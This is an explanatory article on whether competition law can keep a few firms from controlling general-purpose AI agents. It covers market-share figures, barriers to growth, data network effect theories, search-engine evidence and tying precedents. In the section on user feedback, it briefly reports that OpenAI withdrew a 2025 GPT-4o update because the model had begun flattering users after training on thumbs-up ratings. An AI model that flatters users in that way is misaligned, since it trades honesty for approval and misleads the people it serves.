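# Can antitrust prevent a few firms from controlling general-purpose AI agents?

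## What does it mean to control general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks for a person through other software. It can search a shop, fill in a form, move a calendar entry or order a car. Most people encounter these agents in an AI assistant, a consumer product for using a model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Some assistants only answer questions, while others also carry out tasks. A few companies supply most of the assistants in use, and competition authorities have begun to ask whether those companies will gain a lead that rivals cannot close, as Google did in web search. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, is the main legal tool governments have against that kind of position.

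### The layers under one taxi booking

Suppose a user tells a phone to book a taxi to the station in time for the 7:40 train. Several companies are involved in carrying out the request, and most of them can refuse or alter it.

A user's request starts on a device or in an app, and the company that controls that device or app decides which assistant opens. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, Microsoft puts Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp. Companies consulted by France's competition authority complained that such companies' own assistants get privileged access to wake words, sensors and notifications (Autorité de la concurrence, *Avis n° 26-A-05*, 2026). An assistant that cannot read the phone's location, for example, has to ask a user ordering a taxi for the pickup address. A company that controls the device or app can also shut rivals out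 altogether, as Meta did on WhatsApp before regulators ordered it to stop.

The words then go to a model, which works out that the job needs an address, a pickup time and a firm with a free car. The assistant's developer may have trained that model, or it may run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or rent another company's model through an API, a paid connection to a model on the supplier's machines. Renting makes the developer most dependent, because the supplier sets the price, chooses when to change the model and is the only one who can repair it. The supplier often sells a competing assistant too. Governments can also restrict access to models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off everyone who was not a US national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the order some weeks later. A French taxi-booking product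 built on Fable 5 would have needed another model that same day.

Every step the model takes uses computing power, and agents take many steps. The authority cites research in which agentic tasks could use up to 1,000 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers count to measure use) as ordinary ones. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that having an agent organise a complex task costs $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single answer in 2023. Developers without enough data centres of their own rent capacity, often from competitors. Anthropic, for example, gets computing power from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, all of which sell assistants. These suppliers could charge more, or serve their own assistants first when capacity runs short.

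The developer stores a user's earlier conversations, so when booking a ride, its agent can choose the right station and avoid shared rides if the user hates them. The developer also decides how much of that history the user can take to a rival.

Finally, the agent needs a taxi company to send a car. It may reach the company through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic devised for connecting models to outside software, or through a small app that the company has placed inside ChatGPT. The taxi company can block the agent, as Amazon has blocked outside agents from its shop. But the agent's developer decides which taxi companies may connect, on what terms, and how many offers the user sees. An assistant asked about a purchase typically shows a few options, while a search engine lists ten links on its first page. One company told the authority that users of connected apps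 still have to name the service they want, whereas in product recommendations the model picks the merchant. So the claim that developers steer taxi customers is partly a forecast. In France in July 2026, no consumer agent could complete a purchase alone, and the agent in our example would have sent the user to the taxi company to confirm and pay.

Google is strong at nearly all of these layers, from chips and data centres to phones. OpenAI and Anthropic have models and users, but reach those users largely on other companies' devices.

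### Who has the users

The Autorité de la concurrence's best-known figure is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the sector. *AI agents* (2026), its English press release, describes this only as a share of "the market". The full French text shows that the authority took the figure from a news article, and that it is an estimate for May 2026 by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app and web use.

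Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports shares of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, which total 84.4%. These are almost certainly shares of monthly users, because dividing each assistant's monthly users by its share gives nearly the same total, about 2.4 billion. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes the underlying measure as unique users across mobile app and web, so someone who opened both ChatGPT and Gemini in May counts once for each.

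The 84% therefore counts people and doesn't measure what they paid, how long they stayed or what they got done. It also covers more than agents. The authority uses "AI agent" broadly enough to include plain chat assistants, so someone who asked Claude for a recipe counts the same as someone whose agent rebooked a flight.

Other measures give a different top three. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in assistant apps in early 2026, which leaves Claude outside the top three. But the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) noted in May that customers of Ramp, a business payments company, were now spending more on Claude's developer, Anthropic, than on OpenAI. App and web counts also miss API use, as Fortune (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of figures, and many businesses prefer to use the API to build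 AI into their own systems. The consumer market looks concentrated whether measured by users or by hours, but its leader is less settled. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026.

| Assistant | Users | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.1 billion | Monthly users, May 2026, Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday |
| ChatGPT | over 900 million | Weekly users, March 2026, OpenAI's own figure |
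| Gemini | 662 million | Monthly users, May 2026, Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday |
| Gemini | over 900 million | Monthly users, May 2026, Google's own figure |
| Claude | 245 million | Monthly users, May 2026, Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday |
| Muse | over 10 million | Accounts in the US and Canada, October 2026, Meta's own figure |

The two Gemini figures differ by almost 240 million for the same product in the same month, so all of these numbers may be unreliable.

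Products that people adopt specifically as agents are newer and much smaller. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that Muse, the company's personal agent, had reached 10 million accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI's counterpart, Dots, browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through accounts that the user connects. OpenAI launched it in September for its more expensive plans and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots is therefore available to only some of ChatGPT's paying subscribers, who OpenAI said numbered more than 50 million in March.

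### Why starting is easier than growing

A small company can launch an assistant because it doesn't have to train its own model. Amazon's Bedrock service rents out more than 100 models, and Google's Model Garden offers more than 200. Even Amazon and Apple, which can afford to train their own, build partly on other companies' models. A newcomer can spend its money on the interface or on a specialty such as French law instead of on training.

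The Autorité de la concurrence found that companies face the serious barriers when they try to grow, and the first of these is reaching users. One company told it that the main obstacle is often access to the places where people would find an assistant, rather than the model's capabilities. Meta AI is built into an app with 3 billion users, while a start-up has to persuade people to seek out its assistant and change their habits.

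Serving one more user costs an ordinary app almost nothing, but an AI assistant's computing bill rises with every answer, and most consumers are on free plans. The authority cites an estimate that running models will take about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one third in 2023. Legal compliance adds fixed costs that are minor for a large company.

Unequal access to data and software makes it even harder to compete. Established developers have usage records, licensing deals with newspapers and, in some cases, a search engine. An outside assistant may be able to connect to a company's email and documents, but consulted firms said that it rarely gets the same depth of access as the assistant the software's owner built in. Switching is also inconvenient, because a business has to retrain staff and rebuild connections, and a private user loses the history that made the old assistant's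 answers fit. Many people use several assistants at once (economists call this multi-homing), which weakens the leading firms' control, although one assistant can't necessarily take over another's work.

This finding calls for some caution because it comes from an advisory opinion, which accuses no one of breaking the law, and relies heavily on about 40 contributions from companies and other interested parties. OpenAI and Anthropic also fit it poorly, since both grew very large without owning a phone operating system or a messaging app. The authority attributes OpenAI's growth to coming first, and Anthropic's to selling through many channels at once, including the big cloud marketplaces and workplace software such as Slack.

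The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued more generally in its comments to the authority that new AI firms keep raising money, that services are specialising rather than converging on one winner, and that market shares can understate competition in a fast-moving industry. The funding argument is weaker, because it shows that investors will pay for entry, and the authority already accepts that entry is feasible. Claude's 245 million users are better evidence for ICLE's view. But Anthropic reached that number using computing power from companies it competes with, and few start-ups could get the same deals.

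### How the law identifies a dominant firm

An antitrust case about dominance usually begins by defining the market, which is a set of products that customers treat as substitutes. Economists imagine one company owning all of them and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by 5 or 10%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market was too narrow, so the economists add that product and repeat the test. For free assistants, a percentage increase still leaves the price at zero, so the analyst has to ask about a drop in quality instead. It is also unclear whether assistants compete with search engines, or whether a coding agent belongs in the same market as one that books taxis. The 84% figure doesn't resolve these questions, because it is a share of a category that Sensor Tower defined for its own purposes.

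In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market or to attempt it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a company monopolises a market if it has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition, and gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market, and they usually look for a considerably larger share.

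The European Union's equivalent is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows a firm to hold a dominant position but forbids abusing it, for instance by imposing unfair prices or tying one product to another. A firm is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. Since *AKZO* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice has presumed that a firm with at least 50% of a market is dominant, barring exceptional circumstances.

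Both rules are hard to apply to a market with a few large suppliers. Even if all assistants formed one market, ChatGPT's 46.4% would fall just short of the share at which EU law presumes dominance, and no single company holds the 84%. US courts have generally refused to treat several independent firms as a shared monopoly under section 2. EU law recognises collective dominance only where firms act on the market as a single entity, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are visibly competing for users. It is easier to show that a company dominates some other layer, such as a phone operating system or a messaging app, and has used it against rival assistants.

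Another difficulty is that antitrust cases can take many years. The European Commission opened its case over Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, and the Court of Justice gave the final ruling in 2024.

The EU wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA), fully in force since March 2024, largely to avoid that delay. The Commission designates very large platforms as gatekeepers for particular services, mainly based on their turnover or market value and their user numbers. The services come from a fixed list that includes search engines, operating systems and messaging. A gatekeeper must then follow a set of conduct rules from the start, and the Commission does not first need to define a market or prove dominance or abuse.

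By July 2026 the Commission had not designated any AI service. Its staff said in April that some existing duties already apply to AI, and that they would consider whether to designate services such as virtual assistants, a category the rules already list. ICLE points out that, for now, the rules cover AI features that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service but may not cover a standalone assistant, however many people use it.

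### Market power and control

Antitrust law is about market power, the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Control over agents is instead the ability to decide what agents do, whom they serve and what their users see.

If five assistants were equally large, cheap and good, no court would find a monopolist among them. Each developer would still choose which taxi firms could connect, and a user shown three offers would have no way of knowing about a fourth. Competition depends on what customers notice, and they notice a higher subscription price far sooner than a missing taxi firm. The Autorité de la concurrence worries that users cannot check whether a selection serves them or the platform. In a small test, it found that ChatGPT and Gemini relied on rather different websites for shopping questions. Switching assistants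 would not help either if all five developers refused the same task.

Control can also exist without any market share. The US government sold no assistants in June 2026, but it still decided whom Anthropic's strongest models could serve. Conversely, a cloud company might use its market power to overcharge for computing without trying to influence which taxi an assistant books.

Still, control over an agent matters more when the company that has it also has market power. A taxi firm can easily withstand exclusion by an assistant that brings in one customer in fifty, but perhaps not by one that brings in half. French shopping sites get less than 5% of their traffic from AI agents today, but some of the companies the authority consulted expect that share to approach 25% by 2030.

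A remedy can succeed against one of these problems and do nothing about the other. For example, an order that opened every phone to every assistant might well lower prices, but each developer would still choose which taxi firms its assistant uses. Competition-law remedies therefore have to be assessed separately for their effects on market power and on control.

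## Does more user data produce a dominant assistant?

An assistant can improve as more people use it, because its developer learns from their requests, complaints and failed tasks. A better assistant then attracts more users, who give the developer more to learn from. Economists call this a data network effect, and it is a common explanation for Google's long hold on web search. If the effect is as strong for assistants, the market could tip from several rivals to one or very few lasting winners without anyone breaking the law.

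### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

Suppose an agent keeps failing to book cars with one taxi firm because the firm's website has two boxes for the pickup time. After a few hundred failures, the developer notices and trains the agent to fill in both. Economists call this learning across users, because it improves the agent for everyone, including someone who signed up that morning. The agent may also learn within a user, for example by remembering that one user hates shared rides, which makes it more useful only to her.

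User data gives a newcomer a reason to pick the assistant with the most users only if the assistant uses what it learns from some people to serve others better. Someone who has never used an assistant gains nothing from what ChatGPT remembers about a billion other people. Memory matters when an existing user considers switching, because she would have to teach a new assistant everything again. If memory were the only advantage, several assistants could coexist indefinitely, each keeping its own users.

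Hagiu and Wright built an economic theory on this distinction in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020; revised version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2023). In the 2020 draft, an established firm and an entrant compete on price over infinitely many rounds. Each product has a basic value, plus a value from learning that grows with the number of customers served until it reaches a ceiling. All customers are alike and each uses one product per round, so the firm with the better offer gets everyone. The theory therefore assumes a single winner in each round and explains which firm it will be.

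With learning across users, the entrant wins if

s_E − s_I ≥ Δ

where s_E and s_I are the basic values of the entrant's and the established firm's products, and Δ is the established firm's advantage from data. To find Δ, take the value that a firm's learning would add in each future round if it served the whole market from now on, and average it, with later rounds counting for less. Then subtract the entrant's average from the established firm's.

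Suppose learning is worth $100 a year to each user, but only once a firm has served the market for two years, and each year counts 10% less than the one before. The established firm has already served its two years, so its learning is worth an average of $100 a year. The entrant's learning adds nothing for two years, so its average is $81, and Δ is $19. An entrant whose basic product is $20 a year better therefore wins, even though its product is $80 a year worse for the first two years. It sells below cost during those years because it expects to earn the money back later.

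If both products must be free, the entrant can't undercut the incumbent and must be $100 better on its first day. Assistants fall somewhere in between. Most consumers pay nothing, but a developer can still subsidise them by giving away more computing, such as higher usage limits or a stronger model on the free plan. A well-funded entrant can therefore overcome a data disadvantage that would stop one with less funding.

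In this theory, the firm that creates the most value over time wins, so a single winner isn't necessarily a bad outcome. But users gain nothing from the winner's further learning, because the winner can raise its price by as much as its product improves.

Learning within users produces the same threshold, but separately for each person. The entrant must be $19 better to win over someone with two years of history at the established firm. If both firms learn equally well, any improvement is enough to win a new user. Hagiu and Wright also find that the winning firm earns less from this kind of learning, because people who foresee that they will be tied to a product demand a lower price at the start. Many users of free assistants probably don't look ahead, so they get no such discount.

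The two kinds of learning are more dangerous together because they can let a worse product win. Suppose two free products start with no users, learning from everyone is worth $100 a year, and one year of personal history is worth $20. A user who expects everyone else to choose product A will want to choose it too, because she will benefit from their data and would lose her own history if she switched later. Under the same discounting, A can then win even if it is up to $18 a year worse than B, purely because everyone expects it to win. This $18 depends on the smaller of the two values, so the effect disappears if either kind of learning is worthless. It also requires each person to use only one product at a time.

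### When a small lead becomes permanent

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a stronger conclusion. In their theory prices are fixed, as with a free service that sells advertising, and two firms take turns investing in quality. User data makes improvement cheaper. A firm that wants to raise its quality by x pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its market share in the previous round, γ is the general difficulty of innovation and α is the importance of user data. If α is 0.4, a firm with three quarters of the market starts improving at a cost of 0.1 per unit, while its rival with one quarter starts at 0.3. The leader therefore invests more and gains share, which makes its next improvement cheaper still.

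Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, given enough rounds, one firm eventually takes the whole market from almost any starting point. They measure the starting gap in quality on a scale from −1 to 1, where either end means that one firm has every customer. The gaps from which neither firm takes everything within T rounds form an interval shorter than

2 / (1 + α/2γ)^(T/2)

With α at 0.4, γ at 1 and 30 rounds, the limit is 0.13, or about 6% of the scale. With α at 0.05, it rises to 1.38, or 69% of the scale, so the theory predicts little over the same period. How soon a market tips therefore depends heavily on how much user data reduces the cost of improvement.

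Once the market has tipped, both firms nearly stop innovating. The loser has little reason to innovate because it knows the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, and without that competition the leader has little reason to innovate either.

The result depends on demanding conditions. The data must stay with the firm that collected it, which is why Prüfer and Schottmüller favour requiring firms to share it. A larger market share must keep making improvement cheaper, and quality must have no ceiling. With a ceiling, the smaller firm would catch up once the leader ran out of improvements. Quality may also decay, for instance as users' tastes change, which hurts the leader more because it has more quality to lose. With the same α of 0.4 and γ of 1, the proof still holds if quality falls by less than about 9.5% per round.

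A firm can also use data from another market. Prüfer and Schottmüller give the example of Google Maps, which benefited from people's Google searches about places. Google's search logs might likewise help Gemini even though ChatGPT has more users. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that this is now the usual pattern, and that large technology firms gain their advantage by combining data from several markets rather than from any single dataset.

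The two theories differ mainly on how long learning continues. Hagiu and Wright mostly assume a limit to learning, and show that an entrant with less data can win if it learns faster or can eventually learn more. In a shorter article, *Is knowledge power?* (2021), they conclude that learning from customers doesn't guarantee a lasting barrier to rivals.

### How quickly the returns shrink

Suppose the share of tasks an assistant gets wrong is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the amount of user data. Ten times the data then reduces errors by about 21%, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. If a small assistant fails at 10 tasks in 100, one with ten times the data fails at about 8, and one with a hundred times the data fails at about 6.

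The exponent matters a lot. The last column of this table compares ChatGPT with Claude, on the assumption that data grows in proportion to monthly users.

| Exponent | Errors removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve errors | Errors removed by ChatGPT's 4.5 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1 million times as much | 7% |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times as much | 14% |
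| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times as much | 36% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times as much | 53% |

If the exponent is 0.1, Claude could make up ChatGPT's 14% advantage with a modestly better model or a better interface. If the exponent is 0.5, Claude would make more than twice as many errors as ChatGPT, and most users would notice.

Average error rates also hide the leader's larger advantage on rare requests. Suppose an assistant fails half the time at a kind of request it has seen once, and its error rate falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.1 as it sees more examples. If the leader has seen a common request 10 million times and its rival has seen it 1 million times, their error rates are 10% and 12.6%. If they have seen a rare request 50 times and 5 times, their error rates are about 34% and 43%. The leader has ten times as much data in both cases, but its advantage is under 3 percentage points on the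 common request and almost 9 on the rare one.

A smaller firm may have no examples of the rarest requests. If a request comes up once in every 100 million, a firm that has handled a billion requests has seen it about ten times, while one that has handled 100 million has a 37% chance of never having seen it.

More user data helps most when a product learns each request separately, as a search engine does when it records which links people click after typing a particular phrase. A language model applies much of what it learns from one request to similar ones. It can explain how to take a bicycle on an obscure night train without having seen that question before, provided it can find the railway's rules. Data on rare cases probably matters more when an agent has to act, because a small taxi firm's booking form may be unlike any other.

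### What search engines show

Search is the closest precedent with good data. *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2020) uses clicks in Yahoo's search logs to measure the quality of results. Results for a phrase improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching. Learning from many users and learning about each one therefore reinforced each other, which is the combination that worries Hagiu and Wright. Clicks are an imperfect measure, though, since people also click on a result because it comes first.

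In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein and co-authors (2022) tried to separate the effect of data from that of better engineering. They worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, and compared its results with those of larger rivals. Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular searches, and most of the overall gap came from rare ones. They then varied the amount of data Cliqz's algorithm could use, without changing the algorithm, and confirmed that data was responsible. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies because only the data changed. Jens Prüfer, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the tipping theory and has long argued for data sharing.

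Prüfer and Schottmüller also cite McAfee and co-authors (2015), who found that a search engine with more users improves faster and learns about new queries sooner. McAfee was then chief economist at Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing and stood to gain from the argument that Google's size was unfair.

Chiou and Tucker (2014) found no evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines changed how long they kept their logs, including when Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to three. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that Yahoo removed only the information that identified users and kept its totals of what people clicked on. If they are right, the study shows that old personal records do little to make results more accurate, but not how much accuracy a search engine would lose if it had fewer users.

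The search studies support a data network effect that is weak for common queries and stronger for rare ones. They don't show that this effect gave Google its market share. Google also had good engineers and paid to be the default on other companies' devices. A later field experiment by Allcott and co-authors found that many users stay with whichever search engine is set as their default.

### What developers learn from assistant users

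A search engine learns directly from clicks, while a language model learns mostly from text that its developer collected before the product had any users. Usage data therefore has to improve a model that is already good.

The simplest usage data is feedback, such as a thumbs-up. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes it as cheaper than hiring people to rate answers and possibly more representative of real use, but says a lack of standards limits how much companies train on it. Feedback can also make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More such ratings would have trained the model to flatter users more reliably.

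Records of completed tasks are probably more valuable than records of which answers users liked, because a user may like a wrong answer, while it is easy to tell whether a taxi arrived. A developer whose agent attempts millions of bookings learns which websites have changed, where the agent gets stuck and which mistakes users correct. This is the strongest argument for a data network effect in agents, and the effect would be largest on unusual websites, where a smaller rival has few attempts to learn from.

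Not every user adds to this advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. Those customers account for much of the paid work that agents do. A developer can also build copies of shopping and booking sites and have its agent practice on them millions of times without needing any customers.

Companies and researchers disagree about how well such substitutes can replace user data. The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that companies which also own other digital services have usage data that competitors cannot reasonably replicate, although it considered this less of a barrier for specialised agents. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), an article in the *Albany Law Journal of Science & Technology*, argues that engineering workarounds have reduced the need for data, and that having the right data matters more than having a lot of user data.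 Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, add that entrants can buy data or generate it artificially, and that some data soon goes out of date.

The substitutes for user data are convincing for general skills, such as reading a form or comparing two prices. They are weaker for finding out what people want and where agents fail them, because a developer can't build a practice version of a problem it doesn't know about. The developer of a French legal assistant can get around this by hiring lawyers, who know the problems of their field, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to hire experts in almost every field.

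### The lead among models keeps changing

The company with the most users has not pulled further ahead each year, as it should have if usage data decided which model was best. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that models offering the highest performance at a given price usually kept that position for only a few months. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

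The lead kept changing in the autumn. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), when only selected users could try it. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of Google's newest model, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic had far fewer consumers to learn from than Google or OpenAI.

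Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a company with no users can start with a model that would have been among the best earlier in the year. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, this raises the basic value of the entrant's product and leaves the incumbent a smaller lead to protect with its data.

This is good evidence against usage data tipping the market for models toward one dominant firm, but the rankings rely on standard tests, which may miss rare requests and the awkward websites where usage data should help most. The lead has also changed hands within a small group of very rich companies. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition among leading developers, but they also stress how much the business depends on computing power, data and skilled staff. The cost of these could make the market for models more concentrated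 even if user data made no difference. The OECD itself still lists data feedback loops among the risks.

### Users don't simply follow the best model

A company can keep its customers after its models fall behind. If Claude overtakes GPT in October, a ChatGPT user still has her conversations and connected accounts in ChatGPT and is used to using it, and OpenAI may catch up before she switches. So model rankings are weak evidence of which assistant people will use.

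*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* also didn't find a winner-take-all market among assistants themselves, using worldwide app-store data on seven of them from May 2023 to December 2025. ChatGPT has since lost its majority of users, even though it started with a large lead and had collected more conversations than any other assistant. If learning across users were as strong as Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory requires, ChatGPT's share should have been rising.

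Gemini's growth is harder to interpret because market shares don't show what caused it. Google may have gained users because Gemini comes with Android phones, which has nothing to do with learning from user data. It may also have brought useful data from search and maps, in which case data from one market helped a firm in another.

Multi-homing, or using several assistants, also makes the market less likely to tip towards one firm. A person who asks Gemini about recipes and Claude about legal questions supplies data to both, and can compare them without giving either up. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, reports survey data showing that organisations use several AI providers at once, probably to avoid the lock-in they experienced with earlier technologies. This is weak evidence about consumers, because businesses have staff to manage several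 suppliers. Counts of monthly users also don't show how many people use more than one assistant.

Using several competing assistants (multi-homing) may also become less common as assistants turn into agents. Asking two chatbots the same question takes seconds, but few people will want to give two agents access to their email and bank card, and two agents given the same task could make duplicate bookings. Each agent also works better with a full record of what its user has done, which is a reason to give one agent all the work. Switching to another agent then becomes harder, unless the user can transfer that record.

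For now, user data is more likely to produce several large assistants whose users find it hard to leave than a single dominant one. That would still be a problem for competition, because a firm with 200 million settled users could let its assistant's quality slip, or start favouring taxi firms that pay it, and lose few users. But a better rival could still win new users, which is much harder in a market that has tipped to one assistant.

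### Tipping through bargaining power

An agent market could also tip for a reason unrelated to data. Agranat and Gal doubt that data is the main barrier and worry instead about agents' buying power. An agent that shops for millions of people can threaten to take all their business elsewhere, so retailers offer it better terms. Those terms attract more users, which further increases its buying power.

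They imagine an agent that represents 25% of the customers of Target, an American retail chain. Competition law wouldn't normally treat a 25% share as a monopoly, but Target might give in to the agent's demands because it couldn't afford to lose so many sales. The agent could also combine smaller shares from different markets, such as 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers. An authority that looked at one market at a time wouldn't worry about any of these shares, but a shop that sells all three products would face their combined pressure.

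Better technology wouldn't remove this advantage. A start-up could train an open-weight model on artificial data until it shopped as well as the leader's assistant, but the start-up would still pay more for the same flashlight.

The argument depends on agents being able to move purchases from one shop to another, and in France, at least, they still had little power to do so in mid-2026. A threat to move purchases away from Target is also weak if the agent's users would go to Target's website themselves. And the discounts attract users only if the developer passes them on, which it has less reason to do once its rivals are gone.

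## Does bundling an assistant with a phone or an app decide who wins?

Google supplies the operating system on most of the world's phones, so it can put Gemini in front of people who never looked for an assistant. Bundling means selling or installing products together, as when a new phone comes with Gemini. Tying means offering one product only with another, as when a phone maker can get Google's app store only if it also installs Google's search app. Either practice might make an assistant the market leader even if few people would have chosen it themselves.

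### Why a monopolist might gain nothing from tying

From the 1950s onwards, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist can't earn a second monopoly profit by tying another product to the one it monopolises. Suppose one company makes every phone. A phone is worth €500 to each user, an assistant adds €30, and competing developers sell assistants at their cost of €10. The company can charge €520 for a phone, because the user then pays €530 in total for a phone and an assistant worth €530 together. If it sells the phone only with its own assistant, it can charge €530 for the pair but spends €10 on supplying the assistant, which leaves the same €520. If outside developers' assistants are better, and worth €40, tying loses the company €10 per phone, because it could have charged €530 for the phone alone.

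On this view, a company bundles products only when they are cheaper or better together, so a court that forbids bundling harms users. The arithmetic behind this view is right, but it assumes that rivals stay in business no matter how few customers they have, that they never threaten the phone business itself, and that prices can fall as far as competition pushes them.

### When tying pays

Michael Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) shows that when a firm ties one product to another, a rival with high fixed costs may be left with too few customers to survive. Suppose 100 million people own a phone that comes with an assistant. A rival assistant earns €10 a year from each user and has fixed costs of €500 million a year. If half the phone's owners choose the rival, it just covers its costs. If 80% keep the built-in assistant, the rival has 20 million users and takes in €200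 million, so it loses €300 million a year and eventually closes. This can happen even if the built-in assistant is neither better nor cheaper.

The rival could still survive by earning €25 from each remaining user, or by finding another 30 million users on laptops and other phones. A tie is therefore most dangerous when one company controls most of the ways to reach people.

Whinston also found that driving out a rival isn't always worthwhile. If everyone who wants an assistant also owns the phone, the phone maker loses when a good rival assistant disappears, because its phone becomes less useful. It can gain if its own assistant also has users who don't own its phone, since those users lose an alternative. The theory therefore fits Google, which offers Gemini on iPhones and laptops, better than Apple, which offers Siri only on its own devices.

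Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman's *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002) describes a defensive motive for tying. A company that sells an add-on may use the income to compete with the main product later, and tying cuts off that income early. An agent that books taxis, answers messages and pays bills makes it matter less whose phone it runs on. OpenAI is also developing hardware, and Apple alleges that it used stolen information to speed up that work (Zimmermann, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*, 2026).

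Free products give a company another reason to tie, according to Jay Pil Choi and Doh-Shin Jeon's *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints* (2021). Suppose assistants are free and each user brings in €10 of advertising profit. If developers could pay people to use their assistants, competition would push the payment up to €10, and the phone maker could add that amount to the price of its phone. But paying for sign-ups attracts people who take the money and never use the product, so the price doesn't fall below zero, and the developer with the best assistant keeps the €10.

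The phone maker can take that profit by tying. If the rival's assistant is worth €4 more to each user, the phone maker has to cut the price of its phone by €4 to make up for the worse assistant. It then collects €10 in advertising profit per user and comes out €6 ahead. The tie can be profitable even if the rival stays in business.

### What the Microsoft and Android remedies achieved

The best-known tying dispute began after Netscape released its web browser in December 1994. Within four months, three quarters of internet users had adopted it, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). Microsoft feared that developers would write programs for the browser instead of for Windows, which would make Windows easier to leave. It built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows at no extra charge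 and used contracts to keep Netscape off new computers. Carlton and Waldman's theory describes this case well, because Netscape threatened Windows itself.

In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned an order to split the company in two. The court also declined to treat Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows as automatically illegal, because adding functions to an operating system can benefit users. It sent that claim back to the lower court to weigh the harms against the benefits, and the government dropped it.

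Under the settlement that followed, computer makers could install rival browsers and hide Microsoft's, but Internet Explorer stayed in Windows. Microsoft also had to disclose technical information that other companies' software needed to work with Windows. By then Netscape had sold itself to AOL, and Internet Explorer's share kept rising, to about 95%. Google's Chrome overtook it only around 2012. The settlement may have helped Chrome by stopping Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed it, but Chrome was also faster.

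In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for tying its media player to Windows and ordered it to sell a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft sold that version at the same price as the full version. By its own count, it sold fewer than 2,000 copies in the first months, compared with more than 35 million copies of the full version.

For browsers, the Commission instead made Microsoft show European users a screen offering about a dozen alternatives, starting in 2010. Microsoft left the screen out of a Windows update for 14 months, and the Commission fined it €561 million. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that it lost 6 to 9 million downloads as a result of the omission. Mozilla had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide anyway, but the estimate suggests that the screen led some people to download a different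 browser.

In the Android case, which concerned search, the European Commission found in 2018 that Google had illegally required phone makers to install its search app and Chrome if they wanted its app store. As ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* recounts, the Commission concluded that preinstallation made phone makers less willing to add rival apps and users less willing to download them. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a €4.125 billion fine on 2 July 2026.

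Google responded to the 2018 decision by licensing the apps separately in Europe and later showing new Android users a choice of search engines. It auctioned places on the choice screen until 2021, when it made them free. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) found that the European screen had only a small effect on search shares. A similar order in Russia led far more users to switch, probably because Russians already knew and liked Yandex, the local search engine.

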